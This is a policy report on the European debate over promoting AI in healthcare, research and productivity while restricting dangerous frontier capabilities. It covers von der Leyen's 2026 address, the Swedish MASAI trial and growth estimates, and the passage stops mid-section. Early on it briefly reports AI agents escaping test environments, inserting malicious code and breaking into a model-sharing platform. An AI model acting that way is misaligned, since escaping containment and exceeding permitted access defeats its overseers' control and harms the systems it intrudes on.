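# Promoting AI for Health, Science and Growth While Restricting Dangerous Capabilities: The European Debate

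## What is Europe trying to balance?

The European Union wants hospitals, laboratories and factories to adopt artificial intelligence quickly, but it also wants to control the most dangerous abilities of the strongest AI models. Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, set out both aims in her State of the Union address to the European Parliament in Strasbourg on 16 September 2026. As Baraník explains in *The 2026 State of the Union address* (2026), the president uses the address each September to review the past year and set priorities for the next, which helps Parliament hold the Commission to account. Plans announced in the address do not have the force of law.

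Much of von der Leyen's *State of the Union 2026 Address* (2026) was about growth. She called kickstarting the economy her "number one priority" and listed what was weighing on it, including more expensive fossil fuel imports and a trade deficit with China of €1 billion a day. She had already backed AI as a source of growth, telling French employers in late August that it was one of the most powerful productivity levers Europe had, as The National reported in *'Don't be a spectator'* (2026).

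### The argument of the speech

Von der Leyen told Parliament that Europe's prosperity and security will depend above all on climate change and AI. She described herself as an optimist about AI, but the European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), a sheet of quotations and initiatives, also quotes her as saying, "Without addressing these risks, we will never be able to unlock AI's possibilities."

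Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* reports that von der Leyen went on to warn that models now in development will allow hacking on a level nobody had thought possible, and that Europe's adversaries will soon have them. She then turned to self-improving models, which can help build more capable versions of themselves. As early signs of trouble, she cited AI agents (software that carries out tasks on its own) that had escaped their test environments or inserted malicious code. She also mentioned the alarm among developers since the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI agents under test broke into a platform where developers share AI models.

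Von der Leyen then told Parliament that the chief executives of the most advanced AI companies say it is time to slow down on "self-recursive" models, and that governments have no reason to be vaguer about the danger than the people building the systems. Stanciuc notes in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* (2026) that her phrase for the slowdown, to "pace the frontier", comes from an essay that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, had published four days earlier. Reuters described her as backing a "pause" in *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026), but she only wanted a slower pace for models that improve themselves, not for AI in hospitals.

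This is the weakest part of her case. A warning from the companies is some evidence, since they see their models first and a slowdown could cost them money. But they would also help set the terms of a slowdown, and they don't all agree. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had taken the opposite position the day before.

Von der Leyen then turned from AI's dangers to its uses. She argued that Europe can draw the greatest value from AI even if others develop the leading models, and compared AI with printing, which a German invented and all of Western Europe then mastered. Europe's advantage is its industrial companies, whose high-quality data can train models for particular industries. Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech*, call this emphasis on use a major shift from 2025, when European AI was described as "essential to Europe's future ...".

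She used health as her example. She wants her doctor to have instant AI access to all the data relevant to a diagnosis, but she doesn't want a robot to tell her whether she has cancer. She said that AI-supported mammography catches more cancers and catches them earlier, and that screening cuts deaths by about 30 to 40 percent among women who attend. As Help Net Security pointed out, that figure is for screening itself, and she gave none for what AI adds. Teleborsa's *Von der Leyen riceve il blueprint sull'AI industriale* (2026) reports that the same range came up again on 30 November, this time for early diagnosis, alongside the news that almost 350 health organisations had joined an EU network of AI screening centres. The range is easy to mistake for a measure of AI's benefit.

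The European Commission has for years argued, in effect, that Europe can't have the benefits of AI unless it deals with the risks. In a 2023 speech it compared rules for AI to motorway guardrails, which keep traffic on the road and let it proceed safely. In June 2026 von der Leyen drew a comparison with aviation. "We test planes before flying them," she told G7 leaders and technology executives, according to a Reuters report carried by the radio station WDEZ.

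Both comparisons work well where the same product carries the benefit and the danger. Passengers avoid planes they don't trust, and a hospital has good reason to avoid a diagnostic tool whose reliability it can't judge. On this reading, safeguards help people get the benefits by earning their trust. Von der Leyen made the point about hospitals in November, when she said that people can correct an error on a screen but can't undo a wrong action in a hospital. In early December she added that the biggest obstacle would be how societies adapt rather than the technology itself, as Calea Europeană's *Von der Leyen* (2026) reports.

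The comparisons fit the dangers described in the September speech less well. Software that reads mammograms can't hack anything, and every hospital in Europe could buy it before anyone solved the hacking problem. But a wave of AI-assisted attacks on hospital networks would hurt hospitals however good their mammogram readers were. The best case for her claim is probably that the risks of one kind of AI can spoil the benefits of another. The example also suggests that the two aims conflict less often than the speech implies. They conflict when the same model has both beneficial and dangerous uses, or when slowing the strongest models delays something that a doctor or an engineer needs.

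### What she promised

The Commission's sheet and Help Net Security's account together give these promises on AI:

| Aim | Promise | Date or figure |
|---|---|---|
| Control dangerous capabilities | Invite the main frontier laboratories to discuss how Europe can support their efforts to pace the frontier | No date, no companies named |
| Control dangerous capabilities | Work with Canada, the United Kingdom and others on model evaluation, verification, early warning and AI security | None |
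| Spread useful AI | Present initiatives in health, transport, agri-food, advanced manufacturing, and defence and space | November 2026 |
| Build European capacity | Increase Europe's computing power in a clean and economical way | None |
| Build European capacity | Find new ways to combine public and private money for promising start-ups | None |

Only the initiatives for industry came with a deadline. Against hacking, the danger she had put first, she offered partnerships and a meeting.

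Jim Hagemann Snabe, who advises von der Leyen on industrial AI, delivered a first version of the industrial plan on 30 November. His appointment included writing a report on the subject, according to the European Commission's *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence*. He had until March 2027 but delivered this version early because AI was moving so fast. IO+'s *Europe must accelerate to catch up in AI* (2026) lists ten proposals, each with an ambition for 2030 and steps for the next twelve months. Six cover sectors, the original five plus robotics, and four cover the underlying technology.

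Snabe's targets include having 7 percent of Europeans use driverless vehicles by 2030 and raising Europe's share of the world's AI computing capacity from under 5 percent to 15 percent, as ABC Color reports in *Von der Leyen recibe una hoja de ruta para impulsar la IA* (2026). Von der Leyen had promised "game changing initiatives" for November, but the recommendations she received do not bind the Commission, which will take stock in March 2027.

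Her position had changed by then too. In September her view was that Europe didn't need to develop the frontier technology. On 30 November she said that it must be able to create such technology as well as use it, and Yeni Şafak's *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty* quotes her as saying of building frontier models that "we need to speed up here". It is consistent to ask the leading developers to slow down while Europe catches up, but a European company that did catch up would be one more frontier developer to slow down.

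### The basic terms

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. A developer adjusts them during training until the model does its tasks well. Training and running a model both take compute, the computing capacity that chips, data centres and electricity provide.

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks, and companies build them into many products. The term comes from the EU's AI Act. Specialised AI does one kind of task, such as reading mammograms or predicting the structure of proteins. European politicians use "industrial AI" to mean AI in physical and professional work, such as manufacturing, medicine, farming and transport. Industrial AI may be specialised or run on a general-purpose model, and whether a limit on the strongest models would affect it depends largely on which it is.

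Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models available or under development at a given time. A model can stop being frontier AI when better ones appear, even if it loses no ability. Pacing the frontier, as Amodei and von der Leyen use the phrase, means slowing improvements in the top models so that safeguards can keep up, without reducing the abilities of models people already have.

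A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause large-scale harm, such as finding and exploiting software flaws or helping to make a biological weapon. Many of these abilities also have good uses. An engineer has to find a software flaw before repairing it, and searches for it in the same way an attacker would.

How a developer distributes a model determines how much control it keeps. Under structured access, the weights stay on the provider's servers and users send requests to the model. The provider can check who users are, refuse some requests, watch for abuse or end the service. Trusted-access programmes are a form of structured access that gives vetted users capabilities withheld from the public. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them on their own machines, and the developer can't recall the copies. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, points out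 that EU rules can apply beyond Europe's border, but the border doesn't stop people from downloading a model. It cites DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. The EU can require a foreign company to name a representative in Europe, but this achieves little once copies are circulating outside the representative's control.

### Two meanings of concentrated capability

"Concentrated capability" can mean that dangerous abilities are combined in one general system, so that the model that summarises a patient's records can also write code to break into the hospital's network. It can also mean that a few companies or states hold the powerful systems, and everyone else uses them on terms the holders set. The phrase fits the second meaning better, since "dangerous capability" already covers what a model can do.

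In August, Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, warned of a "kill switch", by which he meant that those who control the strongest models, infrastructure or critical components could cut off Europe's access to coerce or punish it. Von der Leyen raised the same concern on 30 November, when she said that if Europe relies on foreign AI, its progress will be "at the mercy of others".

Restricting dangerous AI capabilities can also concentrate access to them in fewer hands. Suppose a new model is very good at finding security flaws in hospital software. To keep it from criminals, its American developer offers it only to a short list of vetted defenders. This makes attacks harder, but a European hospital that wants to find its own flaws before criminals do then needs a place on a list drawn up by a foreign company, and that company's government can close the list.

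In 2026, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, spent weeks petitioning for access to Mythos, a restricted Anthropic model, according to CEPS. Then in June, Anthropic suspended two of its most powerful models for users in Europe and elsewhere after the US Department of Commerce issued an order on national security grounds, China Daily (2026) reported.

Opening the model up has the reverse effect. If the developer published the weights, the hospital would need nobody's permission, but the criminals would permanently have the same file. Building a European model reduces dependence but not the danger. Snabe wants Europe's frontier models to be among the best in cybersecurity, and a model that good at defence would almost certainly be good at attack. Some safeguards, such as thorough testing before release, can reduce the danger without giving anyone else a veto over who uses the model.

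### Who the actors are

The European Commission proposes EU laws and oversees how governments and companies apply them. Henna Virkkunen is its executive vice-president for technology. According to the Commission, its AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act and has gathered experts' advice on how Europe could build frontier AI and secure access to systems built by others. ENISA advises on cybersecurity and supports national authorities, so a model that finds software flaws matters greatly to it. The 27 member states adopt EU laws jointly with the Parliament and run their own armies and health services. Their leaders first discussed AI in depth only in November 2026, in Dublin, and will return to it on 5 February 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*.

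Outside government, the frontier laboratories, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the strongest models and decide who may use them, to the extent Washington allows. European AI companies range from Mistral, a French model developer, to firms that build their products on American models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, spoke to the leaders in Dublin. Safety advocates, such as the Future of Life Institute, press for limits that don't depend on the laboratories' goodwill. Risto Uuk, who leads the institute's European policy work, told Soares and Jahangir that Brussels still had no credible answer for what to do if nobody could show that a system remained under meaningful human control.

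## What has AI delivered for healthcare and research, and which kind of AI delivered it?

Von der Leyen cited breast screening as an example of what AI can do for health, and no other use of medical AI has better evidence. Most of that evidence comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a large Swedish trial.

### The Swedish screening trial

In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. The MASAI trial compared this with a method in which software first gives each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist reads the low- and medium-risk images, two read the high-risk ones, and the software marks suspicious areas for them. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers at four sites in south-west Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to one method or the other.

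*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported how many cancers each method found and how much work each took. A second paper, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), reported the cancers that appeared later.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
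|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers appearing between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (share of these cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists working with AI found 29 percent more cancers than those working without it, or about one extra for every 700 women screened, and did 44 percent fewer readings. The rate of false alarms was almost the same in both groups.

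A screening method can find more cancers without doing more good, because some tumours would never have caused harm. Finding these is called overdiagnosis. The trial's main measure was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next screening. These cancers tend to be aggressive, and a better screening method should result in fewer of them.

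There were 12 percent fewer interval cancers with AI, but chance could easily explain the difference, since the plausible range ran from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. Gommers and colleagues had set out to show that AI-supported reading was no more than 20 percent worse on this measure, and they narrowly did, but they didn't show that it was better. The headline of Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, "Fewer missed cancer cases", is right about the count but makes the result sound more certain than it is.

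The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but finding a harmless tumour raises sensitivity as much as finding a deadly one. With AI, radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening, yet only 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Chance may account for part of that gap. Some of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm.

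*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* takes the optimistic view, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and hadn't reached the lymph nodes. That is encouraging but not conclusive, since some small invasive tumours would also never have caused harm. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, that the trial's analyses didn't measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

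### What screening achieves and what AI adds

MASAI is good evidence for von der Leyen's claim that AI helps screening catch more cancers, and fairly good evidence that it catches them earlier. She also told Parliament that more women survive as a result, but nobody has shown this yet.

Her figure of 30 to 40 percent fewer deaths matches older research on screening without AI. A review of it, published in 2015 by the World Health Organization's cancer agency, found a 40 percent lower risk of death among women who attend screening, according to Queen Mary University of London's *Attending breast cancer screening reduces risk of death by 40 per cent*. The reduction was 23 percent among all women invited, including those who did not attend, as The Irish Times reported in *Mammography screening cuts breast cancer deaths by 40%*.

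Part of the gap between those two figures arises because many invited women don't attend, though women who attend may also be healthier to begin with. Persuading more women to attend could therefore save more lives than reading mammograms more accurately. In The Brussels Times' *EU launches €4b cancer push, aims for equal access to care*, von der Leyen calls for this too, asking for high-quality screening for everyone.

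AI's most certain benefit is that it saves work. Radiologists in the AI group did about 48,000 fewer readings, and breast radiologists are scarce. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* explains that two radiologists read each mammogram in Germany, and that recent guidelines extending screening to younger and older women will add to their workload. A country that can't staff its screening programme may gain more from the saved hours than from the extra cancers found.

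The trial used specialised AI, a program called Transpara from ScreenPoint Medical in the Dutch city of Nijmegen. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes it as a convolutional neural network, a type of program that learns to recognise patterns in images. The trial began more than a year and a half before the release of ChatGPT, and no limit on frontier models would have affected it.

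### Other results from the clinic

Specialised AI has also helped doctors find adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer, during colonoscopies. In a 685-patient randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8 percent of patients when software flagged suspicious spots on the screen, compared with 40.4 percent without it. Most of the extra growths were small, and the trial didn't measure whether fewer people later got bowel cancer. In a separate trial of 900 diabetic patients, a program that screened for eye disease without a specialist caught 87.2 percent of cases and correctly cleared 90.7 percent of those without the disease.

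General-purpose models have a much weaker record of helping doctors. Sánchez found only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, in which doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 76 percent, and those without it scored 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 92 percent.

Today's models are far stronger than GPT-4, which came out in 2023, so the trial is poor evidence of how much they could help a doctor. But a stronger model won't necessarily help more, because the doctors in the trial gained almost nothing from a tool that was better at the task than they were.

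### An AI-discovered drug

Rentosertib is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used an AI program called PandaOmics to choose the drug's target, TNIK, a protein that nobody had previously linked to fibrosis. A second AI program, Chemistry42, generated molecules to block it. Insilico went from finding the target to choosing a candidate for further testing in about 18 months, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*.

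*A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes the first trial in patients, in which doctors in China gave 71 people one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks, mainly to test safety. Rare side effects included liver damage and diarrhoea. By the end, patients taking 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less, according to *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*.

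Current drugs only slow the disease, so an improvement would be a real advance. But each group had only about 18 people, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that progresses over years. The final trial should provide much better evidence. It will enrol 320 patients and treat them for 52 weeks, according to Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026). The first patient received the drug in September.

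Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, is closer to being sold. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026) reports that in two large trials, symptoms improved by at least 90 percent in 61.3 and 51.9 percent of patients, compared with 5 and 4 percent on placebo. Takeda, the drug's Japanese owner, expects an American approval decision in early 2027, and the European Medicines Agency has begun a review.

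BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* probably gives AI too much credit for the drug's design. Nimbus Therapeutics, which developed the drug, relied heavily on software that simulates the physics of molecules. Rentosertib is therefore the clearer test of AI, though its results are less certain.

### AlphaFold and protein design

Proteins carry out most of the functions of living cells, and what a protein does depends largely on its shape. Working out one shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts the shape from the protein's amino acid sequence, often about as accurately as an experiment. DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute have since published more than 200 million predicted structures, all free to use. Two of AlphaFold's developers, Demis Hassabis and John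 Jumper, shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it.

AlphaFold's effect on biology is harder to measure than its accuracy. Google DeepMind, in *AlphaFold: Five years of impact* (2025), cites an analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, a research group, which found that scientists using AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40 percent more new experimental structures. The program therefore seems to have helped scientists do experiments rather than made experiments unnecessary. But the scientists chose whether to use it, and the more productive ones may have been keener to try it.

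AlphaFold is specialised AI. Anyone can download AlphaFold 2's weights, so European biologists could keep using it if DeepMind closed its servers tomorrow.

Until recently, researchers also relied on specialised models to design new proteins. In November 2026 OpenAI showed that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design them too, using reasoning and code. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026), proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of attaching to all five targets in laboratory tests. A protein that attaches to the right target can block it or carry a drug to it, which is how many medicines work.

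OpenAI says about 11 percent of the protein designs bound to their targets (UA.News, *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets*, 2026). A laboratory can test dozens of designs at once, so one success in nine is useful. Still, specialised tools have matched or beaten that rate. *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft* (Pacesa et al., 2025) reports success rates of 10 to 100 percent, depending on the target, for a free program built on AlphaFold. The targets differed, so the comparison is rough.

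GPT-6.2 also had help from specialised models, which supplied some of the sequences and helped choose which candidates to test. The general-purpose model worked somewhat like a scientist who knows which instruments to use. That could matter more than its success rate, because a small laboratory may have the instruments but nobody who can run them all.

### The proofs of autumn 2026

In mathematics, frontier models have gone much further. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next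 day. Mathematicians had already proved many other theorems by assuming the hypothesis, and those theorems now hold without that assumption.

In September about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). They proved that the equations for fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In November Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster proved the same without the outside force, again with much help from AI. On 4 December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major question about the shapes of four-dimensional spaces, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026).

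This will not help patients soon, but it is strong evidence that general-purpose models can now do original research at the highest level, at least where a computer can check the answer.

The proofs also came largely from the companies that own the models. If Anthropic and OpenAI had shut out every outside user, they could probably still have produced most of the proofs. European mathematicians could then have read the results but not used the models. Slowing the models' development, by contrast, would have delayed the proofs.

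### Which kind of AI produced the benefits?

This table separates closing public access to frontier models from slowing their development, because the losses differ.

| Result | Kind of AI | Stage reached | Loss if public access had closed | Loss if the frontier had slowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammogram reading in MASAI | Specialised | In use in several countries | None | None |
| Adenoma detection in colonoscopy | Specialised | In use | None | None |
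| Rentosertib | Specialised | Final trial | None | None |
| AlphaFold 2 | Specialised | In wide use | None | None |
| Diagnosis with GPT-4 | General-purpose | No gain for doctors in one trial | No measured benefit | No measured benefit |
| GPT-6 protein design | General-purpose, with specialised help | Laboratory tests | Outside laboratories couldn't use it | Delay |
| Proofs of autumn 2026 | General-purpose | Proved | Probably few of the proofs | Delay |

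Every benefit to patients in the table came from specialised AI. The frontier models' successes are all in research, in fields where people can quickly detect a wrong answer. A computer can check a proof written in Lean, and a laboratory can soon find out whether a protein attaches to its target, but finding out whether a treatment works takes years.

The table is good evidence about the past, but it is biased towards older technology. MASAI began in 2021 and published its final results in January 2026. If researchers began a trial of a current frontier model today and it took as long, they would finish around 2031. Frontier models would be missing from the medical evidence even if they were already very useful to doctors, so the table is only weak evidence that Europe could restrict them with little harm to its hospitals.

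A general-purpose model can now design proteins by directing specialised models, so limits on general-purpose models could also slow work with specialised ones. A year ago, a policymaker could reasonably have assumed that such limits wouldn't affect protein design. Developers also have reason to restrict protein design itself, since someone could misuse it to make a toxin. This makes it harder to promote only specialised AI, as some safety advocates propose, without losing some of the benefits.

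Restriction would therefore do little harm to the tools hospitals already have, but more to research that has only just begun. The harm to research is hard to estimate because much of what would be lost doesn't exist yet.

### What else limits the gains

Even a perfect model would not get new treatments to patients at once, because clinical trials take most of the time. In *AI Meets IPF*, Insilico Medicine says it takes an average of 13 months to go from starting a project to choosing a molecule for trials, compared with an industry average of two and a half to four years. That would save roughly one and a half to three years. But Zuojun Xu, who leads rentosertib's final trial, expects the trial and approval process to take three to four years even if all goes well, according to Insilico Medicine (2026).

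AI could help more by picking drugs that are less likely to fail, since a failed trial wastes years and a lot of money. Too few AI-discovered drugs have finished testing to show whether AI does this.

The EU can speed up some of this itself. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a Biotech Act meant to make clinical trials faster and a revision of the medical device rules that should bring AI-based tools to patients sooner. Calea Europeană's *Ursula von der Leyen* reports that the health commissioner pointed to both after von der Leyen's speech.

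Staffing is another limit, and AI doesn't simply relieve it, because hospitals need people who can tell when the software is wrong. In the studies Sánchez reviews, people reading scans became much less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong, and training in how AI works didn't fully protect doctors from bad advice. Doctors' skills may also fade. After AI became routine in one group of colonoscopy clinics, doctors working without it found adenomas in 22.4 percent of patients, down from 28.4 percent before. That study only compared two periods, so something else may have caused the drop, but the result is a good reason to keep testing doctors without the software.

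Hospitals also have to check that a product works on their own patients. Sánchez gives the example of a program already in use to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When independent researchers tested it, it scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

Some AI tools depend less than others on healthcare computer systems. Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, told Lund University that it is fairly easy to start using AI in screening, because a hospital in principle only has to connect one piece of software to its existing systems. Many Swedish regions have already begun. But AI that reads mammograms needs only the mammograms. The fuller data that von der Leyen wants her doctor to have may be spread across the systems of a family doctor, two hospitals and a laboratory, which often can't exchange records, so a frontier model may not receive all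 of it.

### Europe's plans for data, science and screening

The European Health Data Space is the EU's main response to scattered health records. The regulation that created it took effect in March 2025, but most of its practical rules start later. From March 2029, health systems across the EU must be able to exchange patient summaries and prescriptions. Scans and laboratory results follow in March 2031.

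The regulation also opens health records to research, including the training and testing of AI. A university or company will apply to a health data access body, which every member state has to set up. The body will check the project's purpose and normally decide within three months, though it can take three more. The regulation allows research to improve care but prohibits using the data to set someone's insurance premium or to target advertising.

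If the body approves, hospitals and other holders must supply the data. The researchers then work on a secure computer system and can take away only results that contain no personal data. They get anonymous records if those are enough for the project, and otherwise records with codes in place of names. Patients can opt out without giving a reason, although a country may make exceptions for some research in the public interest.

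This could especially help specialised AI, since a developer in Nijmegen could train and test a model on patient data from many countries. But the rules for research start to apply only in March 2029 for most data, and in 2031 for some kinds, including genetic data. The Commission is still preparing the technical rules, and member states are setting up their access bodies. Until the rules apply, researchers have to negotiate access under national rules, often with one hospital at a time.

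The Commission has moved faster on its October 2025 AI in Science Strategy. The strategy's centrepiece is RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, which pools computing power, data, funding and talent for scientists who use AI. The strategy set aside €600 million to give researchers more access to compute, and the Commission started a €107 million pilot of RAISE in November 2025. Anything much larger will depend on the EU's next long-term budget, which begins in 2028.

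Compute will help European scientists train the next AlphaFold and run any model whose weights they can download, but it won't give them access to a frontier model that its developer keeps private. That lack of access looked less important when the strategy was written, before GPT-6 designed proteins and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis.

In Turin that same October, von der Leyen announced the network of AI screening centres. Its details and funding were still unclear at the time, according to Agence Europe's *Ursula von der Leyen announces creation of future European medical network* (2025). The network has grown quickly, to almost 350 members in just over a year, but a clinic can join without screening any more women than before. It would be more useful to know how many women the centres screen, how many cancers they find, and how many they miss.

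## How much could AI add to Europe's competitiveness?

When EU politicians talk about competitiveness, they mostly mean productivity. Labour productivity is the value produced per hour worked or per worker. Total factor productivity is how much an economy produces from its workers, buildings and machines taken together, so it rises when a company produces more without adding any of these.

The present debate goes back to *The future of European competitiveness*, which Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published in September 2024. He wrote that Europe's labour productivity had fallen from 95 percent of America's in 1995 to below 80 percent. Europe can't easily make up for this with more workers, because its workforce will shrink. The EU could lose about 30 million workers by 2050, according to Fakti.bg's *EU Has 18 Months to Catch Up with the US and China*.

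Draghi blamed much of Europe's slower productivity growth on how it handled the internet. Europe founded few of the big technology companies and was slow to use digital technology in other industries. He calculated that, excluding the technology sector, European productivity had grown about as fast as American productivity over the previous twenty years. He thought AI gave Europe a second chance and proposed joint AI projects in industries such as carmaking, robotics, energy and health. Ara's *Lagarde warns that Europe cannot miss the AI opportunity* reports that Christine Lagarde, who now heads the ECB, has made much the same case.

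A year after his report, Draghi told a conference in Brussels that Europe's position had become even harder and asked for results in months rather than years, according to Efsyn's *Ντράγκι*. In November 2026, von der Leyen used almost the same words about getting AI into hospitals, factories and farms.

### Estimates of the gain

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) made one of the more cautious estimates. In *AI and Productivity in Europe* (2025), Misch, Park, Pizzinelli and colleagues used a method that the economist Daron Acemoglu had applied to the United States a year earlier. It comes down to one multiplication:

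gain in total factor productivity ≈ share of the economy's work where AI is worth using × average cost saving on that work

Acemoglu estimated that within ten years AI would be worth using on 4.6 percent of American work, measured by value, and would cut the cost of that work by 14.4 percent. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of 0.66 percent over the decade. Misch and colleagues ran many versions of the calculation for 31 European countries and estimated a gain of around 1 percent over five years. The estimated gains were larger in richer countries, partly because saving an hour of work is worth more where wages are high.

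Misch and colleagues also estimated that regulation could reduce the gain from AI by more than 30 percent. That figure combines the effects of AI safety rules, data protection, and requirements that people in certain occupations hold particular qualifications, though it is often quoted as the effect of the EU's AI Act alone. They assumed that the rules would halve AI's reach in the work they affect, but nobody has measured whether they do. If their estimate is right, the loss is about 0.3 percent of output over five years, without counting any benefits the rules might bring, such as making hospitals more willing to trust a product.

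The ECB's estimates are higher. Philip Lane, its chief economist, discussed the effects of AI in *AI and the euro area economy* (2026). Canepa's *AI may boost euro area productivity growth by 4% in 10 years* reports his estimate as more than 4 percentage points of productivity growth in total over the next decade, not an increase of 4 points in the annual rate. Lagarde told the European Parliament in September that AI could add 0.3 to 0.4 percent to GDP each year for ten years if it spread widely, according to Eunews' *Lagarde warns of an AI "bubble"* (2026). This compounds to about 3 to 4 percent over the decade.

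In Normandy, Lagarde put the gain at about €630 billion a year within a decade, or €1,800 for each person in the euro area, as 24 Chasa's *Кристин Лагард* reports. The estimates are consistent, since 4 percent of an economy of roughly €16 trillion is €640 billion. They all depend on Europe adopting AI quickly, and Lane warned that a long energy shock could slow adoption.

In *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), Aldasoro, Gambacorta, Pal and colleagues, from the Bank for International Settlements and the European Investment Bank, used data from more than 12,000 European and American firms to measure the effects of using AI. Well-run firms are more productive and also quicker to try new technology, so comparing users with non-users would be misleading. The economists instead predicted each European firm's use of AI from the adoption rates of similar American firms, which the European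 firm's managers can't have influenced. Using AI raised labour productivity by 4 percent, and the firms didn't cut jobs. Medium-sized and large firms got most of the gain.

*The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026), a working paper for the chambers of commerce, compares AI adoption with labour productivity between 2021 and 2025. It controls for lasting differences, such as one country always being richer than another. Productivity was higher where more firms used AI, and the link was strongest for image recognition, which a factory might use to spot faulty parts, and for process automation. This is weaker evidence that AI was the cause, because firms having a good year have more money to spend on AI.

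| Source | Method | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misch and colleagues (IMF) | Model of which work AI can do | Next five years | About 1% more total factor productivity |
| Lane and Lagarde (ECB) | Projection that assumes wide adoption | Next ten years | Up to about 4% more output |
| Aldasoro and colleagues | European firms, with American peers used to isolate AI's effect | Recent years | 4% more labour productivity in firms using AI |
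| Colajanni | Statistical link between adoption and productivity | 2021–2025 | Higher labour productivity where adoption is higher |

### Why the estimates differ

The two results of 4 percent measure different things, so they don't confirm each other. Aldasoro and colleagues found a gain for firms that use AI, while the ECB's figure is for the whole euro area. If firms producing a fifth of Europe's output adopted AI and each became 4 percent more productive, the economy would gain only 0.8 percent. For the whole economy to gain 4 percent, AI would have to spread to every firm, improve enough to give the average user a much larger gain than firms have had so far, or do some of both.

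The IMF and the ECB disagree less than they seem to. The IMF's estimated gain of 1 percent over five years is about 0.2 percent a year, roughly half of Lagarde's figure. But that estimate is for total factor productivity. When workers become more productive, companies usually buy more equipment for them, which raises output further. In standard growth theory, 1 percent more total factor productivity eventually leads to about 1.5 percent more output per worker. That would bring the IMF's estimate to around 0.3 percent a year, at the bottom of the ECB's range.

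All of these numbers could easily be too low. Misch and colleagues relied on studies of what AI could do in 2024 or earlier, and a model that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis can presumably do a lot of office work that GPT-4 couldn't. Acemoglu's multiplication also leaves out new products and faster science, which may bring the largest gains. But a company can have a brilliant model and still take years to reorganise its work around it. Lagarde said in *The transformative power of AI* that the real question was how long the lasting productivity benefits would take to show.

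Even the higher estimate would not close the productivity gap that worried Draghi. If European productivity is 80 percent of America's and AI raises it by 4 percent, it reaches about 83 percent, provided American productivity stays the same. If American productivity also rises by 4 percent, Europe will be richer but still at 80 percent of the American level. An extra €1,800 per person would be well worth having, but AI can narrow the gap only if it raises productivity more in Europe than in the United States. That is much harder than achieving some gain, and politicians tend to confuse the two when they describe AI as the answer to Europe's lost competitiveness.

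### How many European firms use AI?

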